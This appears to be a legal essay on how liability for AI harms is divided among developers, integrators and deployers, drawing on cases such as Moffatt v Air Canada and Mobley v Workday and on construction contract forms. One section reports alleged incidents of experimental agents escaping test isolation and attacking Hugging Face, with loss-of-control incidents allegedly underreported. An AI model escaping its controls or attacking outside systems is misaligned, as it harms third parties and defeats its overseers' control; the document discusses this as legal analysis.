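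The hospital's developer could argue that the assistant also gave wrong information. The patients would answer that the fault lay in the software that produced the advice, and that software now counts as a product. Their argument looks stronger because a model generates each answer, whereas a newspaper carries text that has already been written. The EU's highest court has not yet decided the point.

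Recital 9 preserves national rules on contract and fault, so patients could also sue the hospital for negligent care. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it (LexisNexis, *EU product liability for AI and software*, 2025). Outside product liability, patients therefore rely on each country's ordinary law.

The old law governs an assistant put into service before 9 December 2026, and lawyers have long disputed whether that law covers software. But under the new Directive, a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can count as putting a new product on the market. A developer that replaces a model version in 2027 could therefore bring an older assistant under the stricter law, even if its contract with the deployer stays the same.

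### American law: removing defences and limiting contract terms

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was partly to blame. The hospital, integrator and developer could therefore still blame one another in a Californian court.

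*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a deployer can hardly call it unforeseeable when an agent exceeds its instructions, because companies have published reports of many such incidents. A defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. This argument would narrow what remains unsettled, but the paper relies largely on Australian and English cases, so American courts may not follow it.

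The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, goes much further. It would let injured people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law, for example over a defective design or a missing warning. A deployer that substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it could be liable in the same way. The bill would also bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights under the Act, fix the forum or procedure for claims, or unreasonably limit liability.

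The bill, which Congress has not passed, would cast doubt on several standard terms in AI contracts, including compulsory arbitration and perhaps the cap on liability at a year's fees. Much of the litigation would be over the word "unreasonably". A developer that earns $600,000 a year from an integrator would call a $600,000 cap reasonable, while the integrator would disagree if it had lost $5 million.

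The federal government would rather use existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, and that President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. The legal experts Eastland interviewed doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. There are few precedents on whether the developer or the user is liable, and the cases so far come from very different areas of law, so relying on liability leaves much of the decision to courts.

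### Moffatt v Air Canada: the deployer answers to its customer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares just after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded about C$812 including interest and fees.

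In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) generalizes from the case, arguing that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company answers for its software as it does for its human staff. Otherwise, he says, a company could save money by replacing people with software and escape blame for the software's mistakes. His argument about incentives is persuasive, but the decision carries less weight because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts.

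Schneier's rule also doesn't cover the developer. If a customer wins against the deployer, the deployer's contract with the developer determines whether it gets anything back. An airline whose contract made it solely responsible for checking output would recover little or nothing. Even with better terms, nobody would start an arbitration over C$812. A contract for a product that serves thousands of people would need a simple formula instead, such as a monthly credit for each proven wrong answer above an agreed number.

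### Mobley v Workday: the supplier answers too

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim to go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because its software rejected or advanced candidates, which employers traditionally do themselves. In May 2025 she let the age claims proceed, provisionally, on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither order decided whether Workday discriminated.

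If the theory succeeds, a supplier can be liable directly to people who never dealt with it, whatever its customer contracts say about who makes the hiring decision. It could also face claims from applicants to hundreds of employers at once.

The cost of a discrimination claim is unusually difficult to recover from someone else. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that federal law gives an employer who has paid for discrimination no right to make another responsible party contribute, and a construction case suggests that a contract may not provide that right either. In *Equal Rights Center v Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the owner of apartment buildings settled a lawsuit over access for disabled people and tried to recover its costs from the architect, including under their contract. A federal appeals court refused, reasoning that an owner who could pass on the whole cost would have less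 reason to obey the law. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI screening, an employer and its supplier could each be left with its own share, even if their contract said otherwise. For duties of this kind, a contract is more useful for preventing the breach, for example by requiring regular tests for bias, than for shifting the cost afterwards.

### The Munich ruling: an order to stop

In LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court ruled on 28 May in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Two related publishing companies had found that a search for one of their names with "scam" produced a summary beginning "Yes". The summary described them as using subscription traps and changing names to avoid identification. The AI had mixed them up with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the one cited first did not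 mention the publishers.

The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google argued that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement is not harmless just because readers could disprove it, particularly when it appears complete in itself. It also noted that the publishers could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. Limiting Google's duty to obvious errors would have left some victims with nobody to sue.

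The Munich order is an interim injunction that carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach and awards no damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) places the ruling in a line of German decisions, including one from Hamburg about a claim that a chatbot made up. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will probably rule on a related case from Hamm.

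Google both developed the AI and ran the service, so it had no supplier to claim against. Liability would be harder to assign if a company ran a similar service on another developer's model. The company chose to offer the AI, which on the Munich court's reasoning suggests that it should be liable, but it does not control the model, which suggests that the developer should be. The standard contract term requiring customers to warn their own users to check the output would not protect the company against claims from people the output defames, since the court did not accept that users' ability to check was an excuse.

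An indemnity could repay the fine, but under an injunction the company would still have to stop the statement appearing, and perhaps only the developer could do that reliably. The contract should therefore require the developer to help customers comply with court orders within a fixed time, and allow them to switch the feature off in the meantime without paying for it.

### California v OpenAI: harm with no deployer

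California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack that began in OpenAI's testing. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July experimental agents escaped from a research environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI allegedly removes some safeguards while it experiments, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and describes similar attacks on other organisations' systems.

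OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised some of Hugging Face's systems, so the dispute is mainly about whether its precautions and public statements were adequate. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI is also accused of obstructing the state's investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

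The state wants court orders to stop the practices and remove what it calls a public nuisance, the return of improperly obtained money and profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty will depend more on how the court counts violations than on the rate. It would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers that way.

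The case falls entirely outside the chain of contracts that a standard form would govern. There was no integrator or deployer, so OpenAI had no one to blame or seek reimbursement from. It cannot pass the penalties to an insurer either, because Californian law bars insurance for penalties in this type of lawsuit. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for its losses, because the state's case concerns the public interest.

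### Construction puts safety duties in statute

In Great Britain, the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 impose safety duties that the parties to a building project cannot waive by contract, and breaching them is a crime. The client, who orders the work, must make suitable arrangements for managing safety and give the designers and contractors the relevant information. Designers must remove foreseeable risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If there will be more than one contractor, the client must appoint in writing a principal designer to coordinate safety before the work starts and a principal contractor to coordinate it on site.

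The most useful rule for AI is that a client that appoints nobody has to carry out those duties itself. This removes the uncertainty that arises when a contract leaves out a risk. If a similar law applied to the hospital's assistant, the hospital group would have to name one company, probably the integrator, to coordinate the safety of the assembled product. If it named nobody, it would have to do that work itself.

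Naming a dutyholder isn't enough if everyone still relies on somebody else. On 14 June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread up combustible cladding added in a recent refurbishment. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that everyone involved in choosing the materials for the outside wall thought someone else was responsible for making sure they were safe. The cladding subcontractor, Harley, seems to have believed that it didn't need to think much about fire because others on the project, and ultimately the council's building inspectors, would make sure the design was safe. The fire engineers, Exova, never completed their fire safety strategy. The inquiry also found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products behaved in fire.

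The project had a building contract based on a standard form, and construction safety regulations applied to it, but neither prevented the failure. The contract made the main contractor, Rydon, responsible for the design, but that did not ensure that anyone at Rydon or its subcontractors checked the cladding. The safety regulations largely protect people during construction and maintenance, and the residents' safety depended mainly on separate building rules. Since October 2023, those rules in England have also named dutyholders who must plan and monitor compliance.

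The Building Safety Act 2022 also lets the High Court make a company liable for an associated company's building defects where that is just and equitable. This deals with property developers who built each block of flats through a separate company with no assets. An AI equivalent would stop an AI developer from escaping liability by selling its riskiest products through a thinly funded subsidiary. An indemnity from such a subsidiary would be worth little, however well drafted.

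### Harm that no company could pay for

Liability and contracts both depend on somebody being able to pay. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of an accident that would cost society $500 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year. The developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would save society $250 million a year but the developer only $25 million. A developer that looked only at its own costs would not buy it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

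A better contract between the developer and a deployer would not change that calculation. The two companies will agree on precautions that are worth the cost to them, and they will count harm to outsiders only as far as they expect to pay for it. Insurance doesn't solve this problem, because insurers limit how much they will pay after one event. Compensation would also fail after a large enough disaster, since the dead cannot receive it and the survivors may be unable to show which system harmed them.

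Liability, which Bessent and Sacks prefer, has some advantages over regulation. Developers know their models better than regulators do, and a rule written for one generation of models may be obsolete by the next. A court can judge each accident on its facts, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. These advantages depend on the defendant being able to pay and the harm being traceable. Those conditions fit Moffatt's refund and the hospital's patients much better than they fit a disaster.

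For the largest harms, then, the law has to require precautions before an accident happens. Nuclear power is the clearest precedent. Under the main international conventions, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable to victims, even if a supplier was at fault, and that liability is usually capped. Victims know whom to sue, but suppliers have less reason to be careful, and only the state pays for damage above the cap. Governments therefore also license and inspect the plants.

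A public rule for AI would have to cover the developer's own testing as well as its sales, because no customer is there to insist on precautions during testing. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. A law could have required these measures in advance, but requiring isolation alone might have changed little, because OpenAI already had controls meant to isolate its agents and the agents got past them. The rule would also need to require someone outside the company to try to break out of the test environment before the developer put its most capable agents inside.

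## Who would write a standard form for AI, and would companies use it?

Most of the clauses proposed for the hospital group need the developer's agreement, and a developer with thousands of customers has little reason to negotiate them with one integrator. It might accept them if every serious customer asked for the same text. The construction industry reached roughly that position over about a century, with help from banks, courts and eventually Parliament.

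### How construction got its forms

A British builders' association issued the first standard building contract in 1866, according to Armitage, in *The rebirth of the standard form*. The association argued that a builder cannot price an unfamiliar legal condition without consulting a solicitor, and should not have to. Later forms came from bodies that brought the client's and the builder's sides together. Architects and builders set up Britain's Joint Contracts Tribunal (JCT) in 1931, and it now also represents clients and subcontractors. FIDIC, whose engineers work for employers but deal with contractors every day, published its first form in 1957 together with a contractors' federation. Jones and Biser, in *To What Extent is there an International Construction Law?*, trace its text to the forms of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, which lawyers from other legal traditions have since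 refined.

Development banks then gave people a reason to use FIDIC's form. According to Jones and Biser, the World Bank and similar lenders require the 1999 or 2017 forms on projects they finance, and users in more than 150 countries have adopted FIDIC's contracts. For years each bank added its own amendments, until FIDIC and the banks published a single harmonised version of the Red Book in 2005.

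Wide use of FIDIC's construction contracts has produced decisions on what their clauses mean. Jones and Biser call these decisions "soft precedent", since an arbitrator in one country need not follow a court in another but will usually want to know what it decided. In 2014, for example, Switzerland's highest court held that the dispute board in FIDIC's 1999 Yellow Book was, as a rule, a compulsory step before arbitration. An AI contract that refers to "an experienced integrator" would have no earlier decisions to draw on, so the first few disputes about it would be expensive and hard to predict. Even the meaning of FIDIC's clauses is only partly settled. Jones and Biser conclude that the forms have converged but the law behind them has not, so users still adapt them for each country.

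### What Parliament added in 1996

By the early 1990s, Britain's building industry had plenty of standard forms, but few firms trusted one another. Ellis (2020), in *Regulating Commercial Contracts*, explains that firms had no effective sanction when the other side broke the contract, and that powerful firms imposed terms such as "pay when paid", under which a subcontractor is paid only after the contractor has been paid. The industry asked the government for help, and together they commissioned a review led by Sir Michael Latham. Latham recommended the more cooperative NEC form. He also recognised that a stronger party could delete a form's protective clauses, so he called for legislation on the two points he considered most important.

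The result was Part II of the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996. Either party to a construction contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator "at any time". The adjudicator normally has 28 days to decide, and both sides must follow the decision unless a court, an arbitrator or a later agreement changes it. If the contract's procedure falls short of the Act, a statutory scheme replaces it. The Act also bans most pay-when-paid terms. Parliament left the courts to work out how to enforce adjudicators' decisions. The courts have usually enforced even decisions that contained mistakes, requiring the loser to pay before challenging the result.

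A similar law for AI would let the hospital's integrator take its $80,000 claim to an adjudicator in the week it arose, even if the developer's terms required arbitration. The law would also need to apply even if the parties had chosen foreign law, as the 1996 Act does for building work in Great Britain. Otherwise a developer could avoid it by naming another country's law in its terms.

Some scholars doubt that commercial parties need this protection. Jonathan Morgan argues that business relationships generally work without contract law, which matters only once they have broken down. Ellis replies that the evidence for this comes from markets where something other than law already restrains the stronger firms, such as the American cotton trade, whose associations run their own rules and tribunals. She argues that legislation can make trust possible in markets without such restraints.

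The AI market seems closer to Ellis's description. An integrator's ability to switch developers is a real restraint, but no trade association disciplines a developer that treats its customers badly. The 1996 Act also succeeded partly because organised bodies of construction clients and contractors helped to write it. The hospitals, shops and small software firms that buy AI models have hardly begun to organise.

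### Why shared terms spread, and why people still change them

Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner, American law professors who studied corporate bonds in the 1990s, distinguished two benefits of a standard term. One comes from past use, because lawyers have already tested the wording and courts may have interpreted it. The other comes from future use, because if many companies keep using a term, courts will keep interpreting it, lawyers will keep advising on it, and more people will know it. Both benefits grow with the number of users, so a form is unattractive until it is popular.

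Suppose an integrator signs 30 contracts a year. Reviewing an unfamiliar contract costs it $5,000, and reviewing one on a form it knows costs $1,000. Learning the form costs $20,000 once. If only one customer in thirty uses the form, the integrator saves $4,000 a year and recovers the cost of learning it in five years. If half of them use it, the integrator saves $60,000 a year and recovers the cost in four months. No firm wants to be the first to adopt a form, which is why the development banks mattered so much. The same effect can keep a bad form in use, because a firm loses money if it drops the form while others keep using it.

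Firms that use a standard form often amend it. Armitage writes that his company uses the JCT's 2024 design-and-build form on most projects, and that nearly every one comes with a schedule of amendments that can take a day to understand. In the study of 454 projects on FIDIC's forms, parties changed the dispute board clause more than any other. In October 2024 the Construction Leadership Council, a joint body of the British government and industry, asked clients to stop adding onerous or uninsurable terms. It set three rules: start from the unamended form, explain each change, and show all the changes in one document.

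Armitage thinks lawyers amend forms to move risk from the employer to the contractor and to earn fees. He relies on his own experience, not a survey, and his company signs these contracts and has an interest in lighter terms. Some amendments are also justified, for example by a local law or an unusual site. Still, his complaint points to a fault that an AI form could avoid. The JCT locks its templates, so lawyers put their amendments in a separate document and everyone has to read the two together. An AI form should come as an editable file that shows every change. Its publisher could refuse to let anyone use its name on a contract that dropped an important term, such as the duty to warn other customers about a dangerous fault.

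### The AI clauses that already exist

Several public bodies and associations have published AI contract terms, but none of these terms cover the whole chain from developer to deployer the way a FIDIC contract and its matching subcontract cover a building project.

| Terms | Who writes them | Whom they favour | Safety and incidents | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses for public buyers (2025) | A procurement group supported by the European Commission | The public buyer | Turn the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems into promises; the supplier must correct faults and tell the buyer | Left to the main contract |
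| Voluntary terms under Article 25(4) of the AI Act | The EU's AI Office, if it chooses to | Depends on the drafting | Would cover the information and help a provider needs from its suppliers | The Act prescribes nothing |
| Society for Computers and Law's sample clauses (2023) | British technology lawyers | Whoever selects the clauses | Sample wording to adapt | Left to the main contract |
| Australian model clauses (2025) | The government's Digital Transformation Agency | The government buyer | A seller needs approval to use AI in its work and must keep records | Left to the main contract |
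| AIAC software form (2021) | An arbitration centre's committee | Neither side clearly | Agreed tests before acceptance | Negotiation, then arbitration |
| US federal clause (2026) | The General Services Administration | The government buyer | Deadlines for reporting incidents and model changes | Ordinary federal procedure |

The EU model clauses are the most thorough on safety. They are based on terms the city of Amsterdam developed for buying algorithms, and the 2025 version has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The supplier promises risk management, logging, human oversight and suitable accuracy, and the buyer can audit it. But the clauses deliberately omit liability, payment and governing law, so a public hospital group that used them would know the integrator's duties and still have no rule for dividing a $5 million loss.

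The AI Office may write model terms for the agreements that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It must take account of particular sectors when writing them and publish them free of charge. Nobody has to use the terms, and the article gives no legal advantage to those who do.

The Society for Computers and Law's clauses are useful to lawyers, who can choose among them when drafting a contract. But two contracts that draw on these clauses can differ on every important point, so decisions about one are little help in interpreting the other.

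Writing a standard contract is much easier than getting companies to use it. The AIAC launched its form fourteen months after Pollard proposed it. An arbitration centre can publish a form and train people to use it, but unlike a lender, it can't withhold a loan from a company that prefers its own terms.

### The American government's clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, does have money to withhold. Its first draft of AI contract terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and strongly favoured the buyer. The draft overrode any conflicting supplier terms and made the contractor responsible for the AI company whose system it supplied. The government could use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system was not allowed to refuse a request because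 of the supplier's policies.

The draft also contained terms that the hospital would want. Before retiring a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the replacement alongside it for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. It had to warn the government within seven days of finding that a change had weakened the model's safeguards or accuracy. The government could test the system at any time with its own questions, without revealing them, and suspend it until the supplier had fixed any problem. The contractor had to report incidents to the government within 72 hours and keep logs for at least 90 days. However, the draft borrowed its definition of an incident from information security law, so it would cover a leak of patients' records but probably not wrong advice about a blood thinner.

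GSA published a much-revised draft in June. It covered only large language models that process government data, and it replaced the contractor's blanket responsibility with separate duties for four roles. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the developer trains the model, the operator hosts it, the integrator adapts it to a use, and the service provider delivers the finished product to the government. This chain is nearly the same as the hospital's, and the contractor had to pass on to each company in it the duties for its role.

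*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the other changes. The contractor would give 30 days' notice before replacing a model and describe any way to undo the change. It could use signed statements from its suppliers to prove that they complied, which helps where a developer will not accept new contract terms. A cap, with the percentage left blank, would limit what the contractor owed for the cost of removing a system. The contractor owed that cost only if it had breached the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require truthful and politically neutral answers, and had failed to fix the breach after a warning.

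The June draft also narrowed the government's licence to the purposes of each contract. Lawyers disagreed about whether it kept the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues list the ban among the provisions that stayed, while the law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* that GSA removed it. If specialists can read the same draft in opposite ways, a small integrator has little chance of interpreting it correctly.

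Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were still unhappy with the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, called the duties to be passed down the chain unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may never have dealt with the contractor that downloaded its model, in which case they have no contract that could include the duties.

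GSA issued the final clause around the start of October as a "deviation" from its procurement rules, which let it use new terms before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) advises private buyers to copy how the clause links notice of a model change to access to the successor model and testing by the buyer, but not to expect GSA's bargaining power.

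Disputes under the clause follow the usual federal process, in which a contracting officer decides a claim first and the contractor can appeal to an independent board or a court. The officer resembles FIDIC's Engineer but works directly for the buyer. A developer working as a subcontractor generally cannot bring a claim in its own name.

### Why developers would sign

The chief obstacle to a standard form is that a few developers write their own terms and most customers can only accept them. Customers also gain little leverage over liability by threatening to switch, because the developers' liability terms are so alike.

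Powerful sellers have adopted shared terms before, though usually for reasons that AI developers lack. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, founded by banks in 1985, wrote the master agreement that governs most privately negotiated derivatives. A bank may owe money on one trade and be owed money on the next, so it benefits from a contract that is fair to both sides. AI developers sell far more to their customers than they buy from them.

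The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad are a more hopeful precedent. The European Commission wrote them, and the parties may not alter them. Large American technology companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, include them in their data agreements with customers because the clauses are the easiest way to make the transfer lawful. If using the Article 25(4) terms counted as proof that a supplier had met its duty to help, developers would have a similar reason to sign them.

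A form could also start with the contract between an integrator and its customer, where the parties are more equal. A hospital group that pays its integrator $2 million a year has some bargaining power. The form could include a one-page schedule for the developer to sign, covering notice of new versions, how long old versions stay available, and a contact for incidents. If the developer refused, the integrator would have to write "not agreed" beside each item. The hospital would then know before signing which risks nobody had accepted, and could have a nurse check the messages or choose a different product.

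### When the buyer is strong too

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when neither side has to accept the other's terms. This account of the negotiations follows the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had given the department a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get, which allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could not directly see how the department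 used the model or block a use technically.

Tailoring the terms to each customer had worked well until then. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to adjust the model, and nothing in the court record suggests the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome.

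In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Both positions have parallels in construction, where an engineer may refuse to certify a floor for a load that nobody has tested, and an employer does not expect the contractor to decide what the building is for.

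On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it did not, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full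 court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A dispute board could not have settled this quarrel, because the two sides agreed on what the existing terms meant but disagreed on what the next ones should be. A standard form could have provided that, if negotiations failed, the old terms would continue for a fixed period, the supplier would help the customer move to another product, and neither side would owe damages for refusing new terms. Anthropic offered several times to help the department switch. But no contract could have stopped the government from using its powers as a government, and a government customer may prefer those powers to any exit clause.

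Companies outside the negotiation had the most to lose from the lack of an orderly exit. Hegseth's order would have forced military contractors to drop Anthropic even for work unrelated to defence, although they had no part in the argument over weapons. Judge Lin blocked that order. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the later appeal ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. An integrator's contracts should therefore state who pays for the change if a government order removes the model.

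### Who could play the development banks' part

Governments are the obvious candidates to write a standard form, and GSA has already started. A developer that has the staff and systems to give one large customer 30 days with a new model could offer the same to hospitals at little extra cost. But governments put other aims into the same document, as GSA did with political neutrality. Each government also writes its own clauses, so a supplier selling in Brussels, Canberra and Washington has to satisfy three sets. The development banks had the same problem and solved it with a harmonised text. The banks could also act on AI directly, since the World Bank lends governments money for computer systems as well as dams.

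Insurers can move quickly, as the spread of AI exclusions in 2026 showed. An insurer could offer a lower premium to an integrator whose contracts used the form, but it would want evidence that the form's clauses reduced losses, and there is none yet.

Large buyers could act together. If 400 hospital groups each bought an assistant like the one in the example, their integrators would pay developers $240 million a year in model fees. A developer can ignore one $600,000 account, but it would probably listen to all 400 buyers together. Hospitals already buy drugs and equipment through purchasing organisations, so they would not need to create a new body.

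Cloud marketplaces could also write a standard form. Amazon's and Microsoft's marketplaces already offer a standard contract that software sellers can adopt instead of their own, so a customer that has approved it once can buy from many sellers. Amazon and Microsoft could add AI safety terms to these contracts. But both companies also sell their own AI products and have invested in leading developers, so a form they wrote alone would probably favor suppliers.

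### Limits from competition law

Competitors that agree on contract terms can break the law even if each term looks sensible. In *Paramount Famous Lasky Corp. v. United States* (1930), ten film distributors that controlled about 60% of the American market had agreed to deal with cinemas only on one standard contract, which required arbitration. All ten could demand a deposit from any cinema that refused to arbitrate or obey an award, and stop supplying it with films if it did not pay. The distributors pointed out that the contract had taken six years of discussion to develop. The Supreme Court held that the arrangement illegally restrained trade, even if arbitration suited the film business.

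An AI form that the three largest developers agreed on and imposed on everyone else would look uncomfortably similar. But under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, standard terms are unlikely to harm competition if any competitor can take part in writing them, nobody has to use them, and anyone can obtain them. The risk is higher when the terms affect prices or determine what the product is.

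A liability cap works much like a price, because a developer that accepts a higher cap will charge more for the model. If rival developers agreed not to accept liability above a year's fees, they would give up one of the few ways they could compete for safety-conscious customers. The form should therefore leave the cap, the notice periods and the maximum rate of wrong answers blank for each developer and deployer to fill in.

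Customers also need to be careful when they act together. Hospital groups can usually negotiate and buy jointly if their combined market share is modest, but agreeing to boycott any developer that rejects the form would be much riskier. The safest author would be a body like the JCT that is open to developers, integrators, deployers and insurers and publishes a form any of them may decline.
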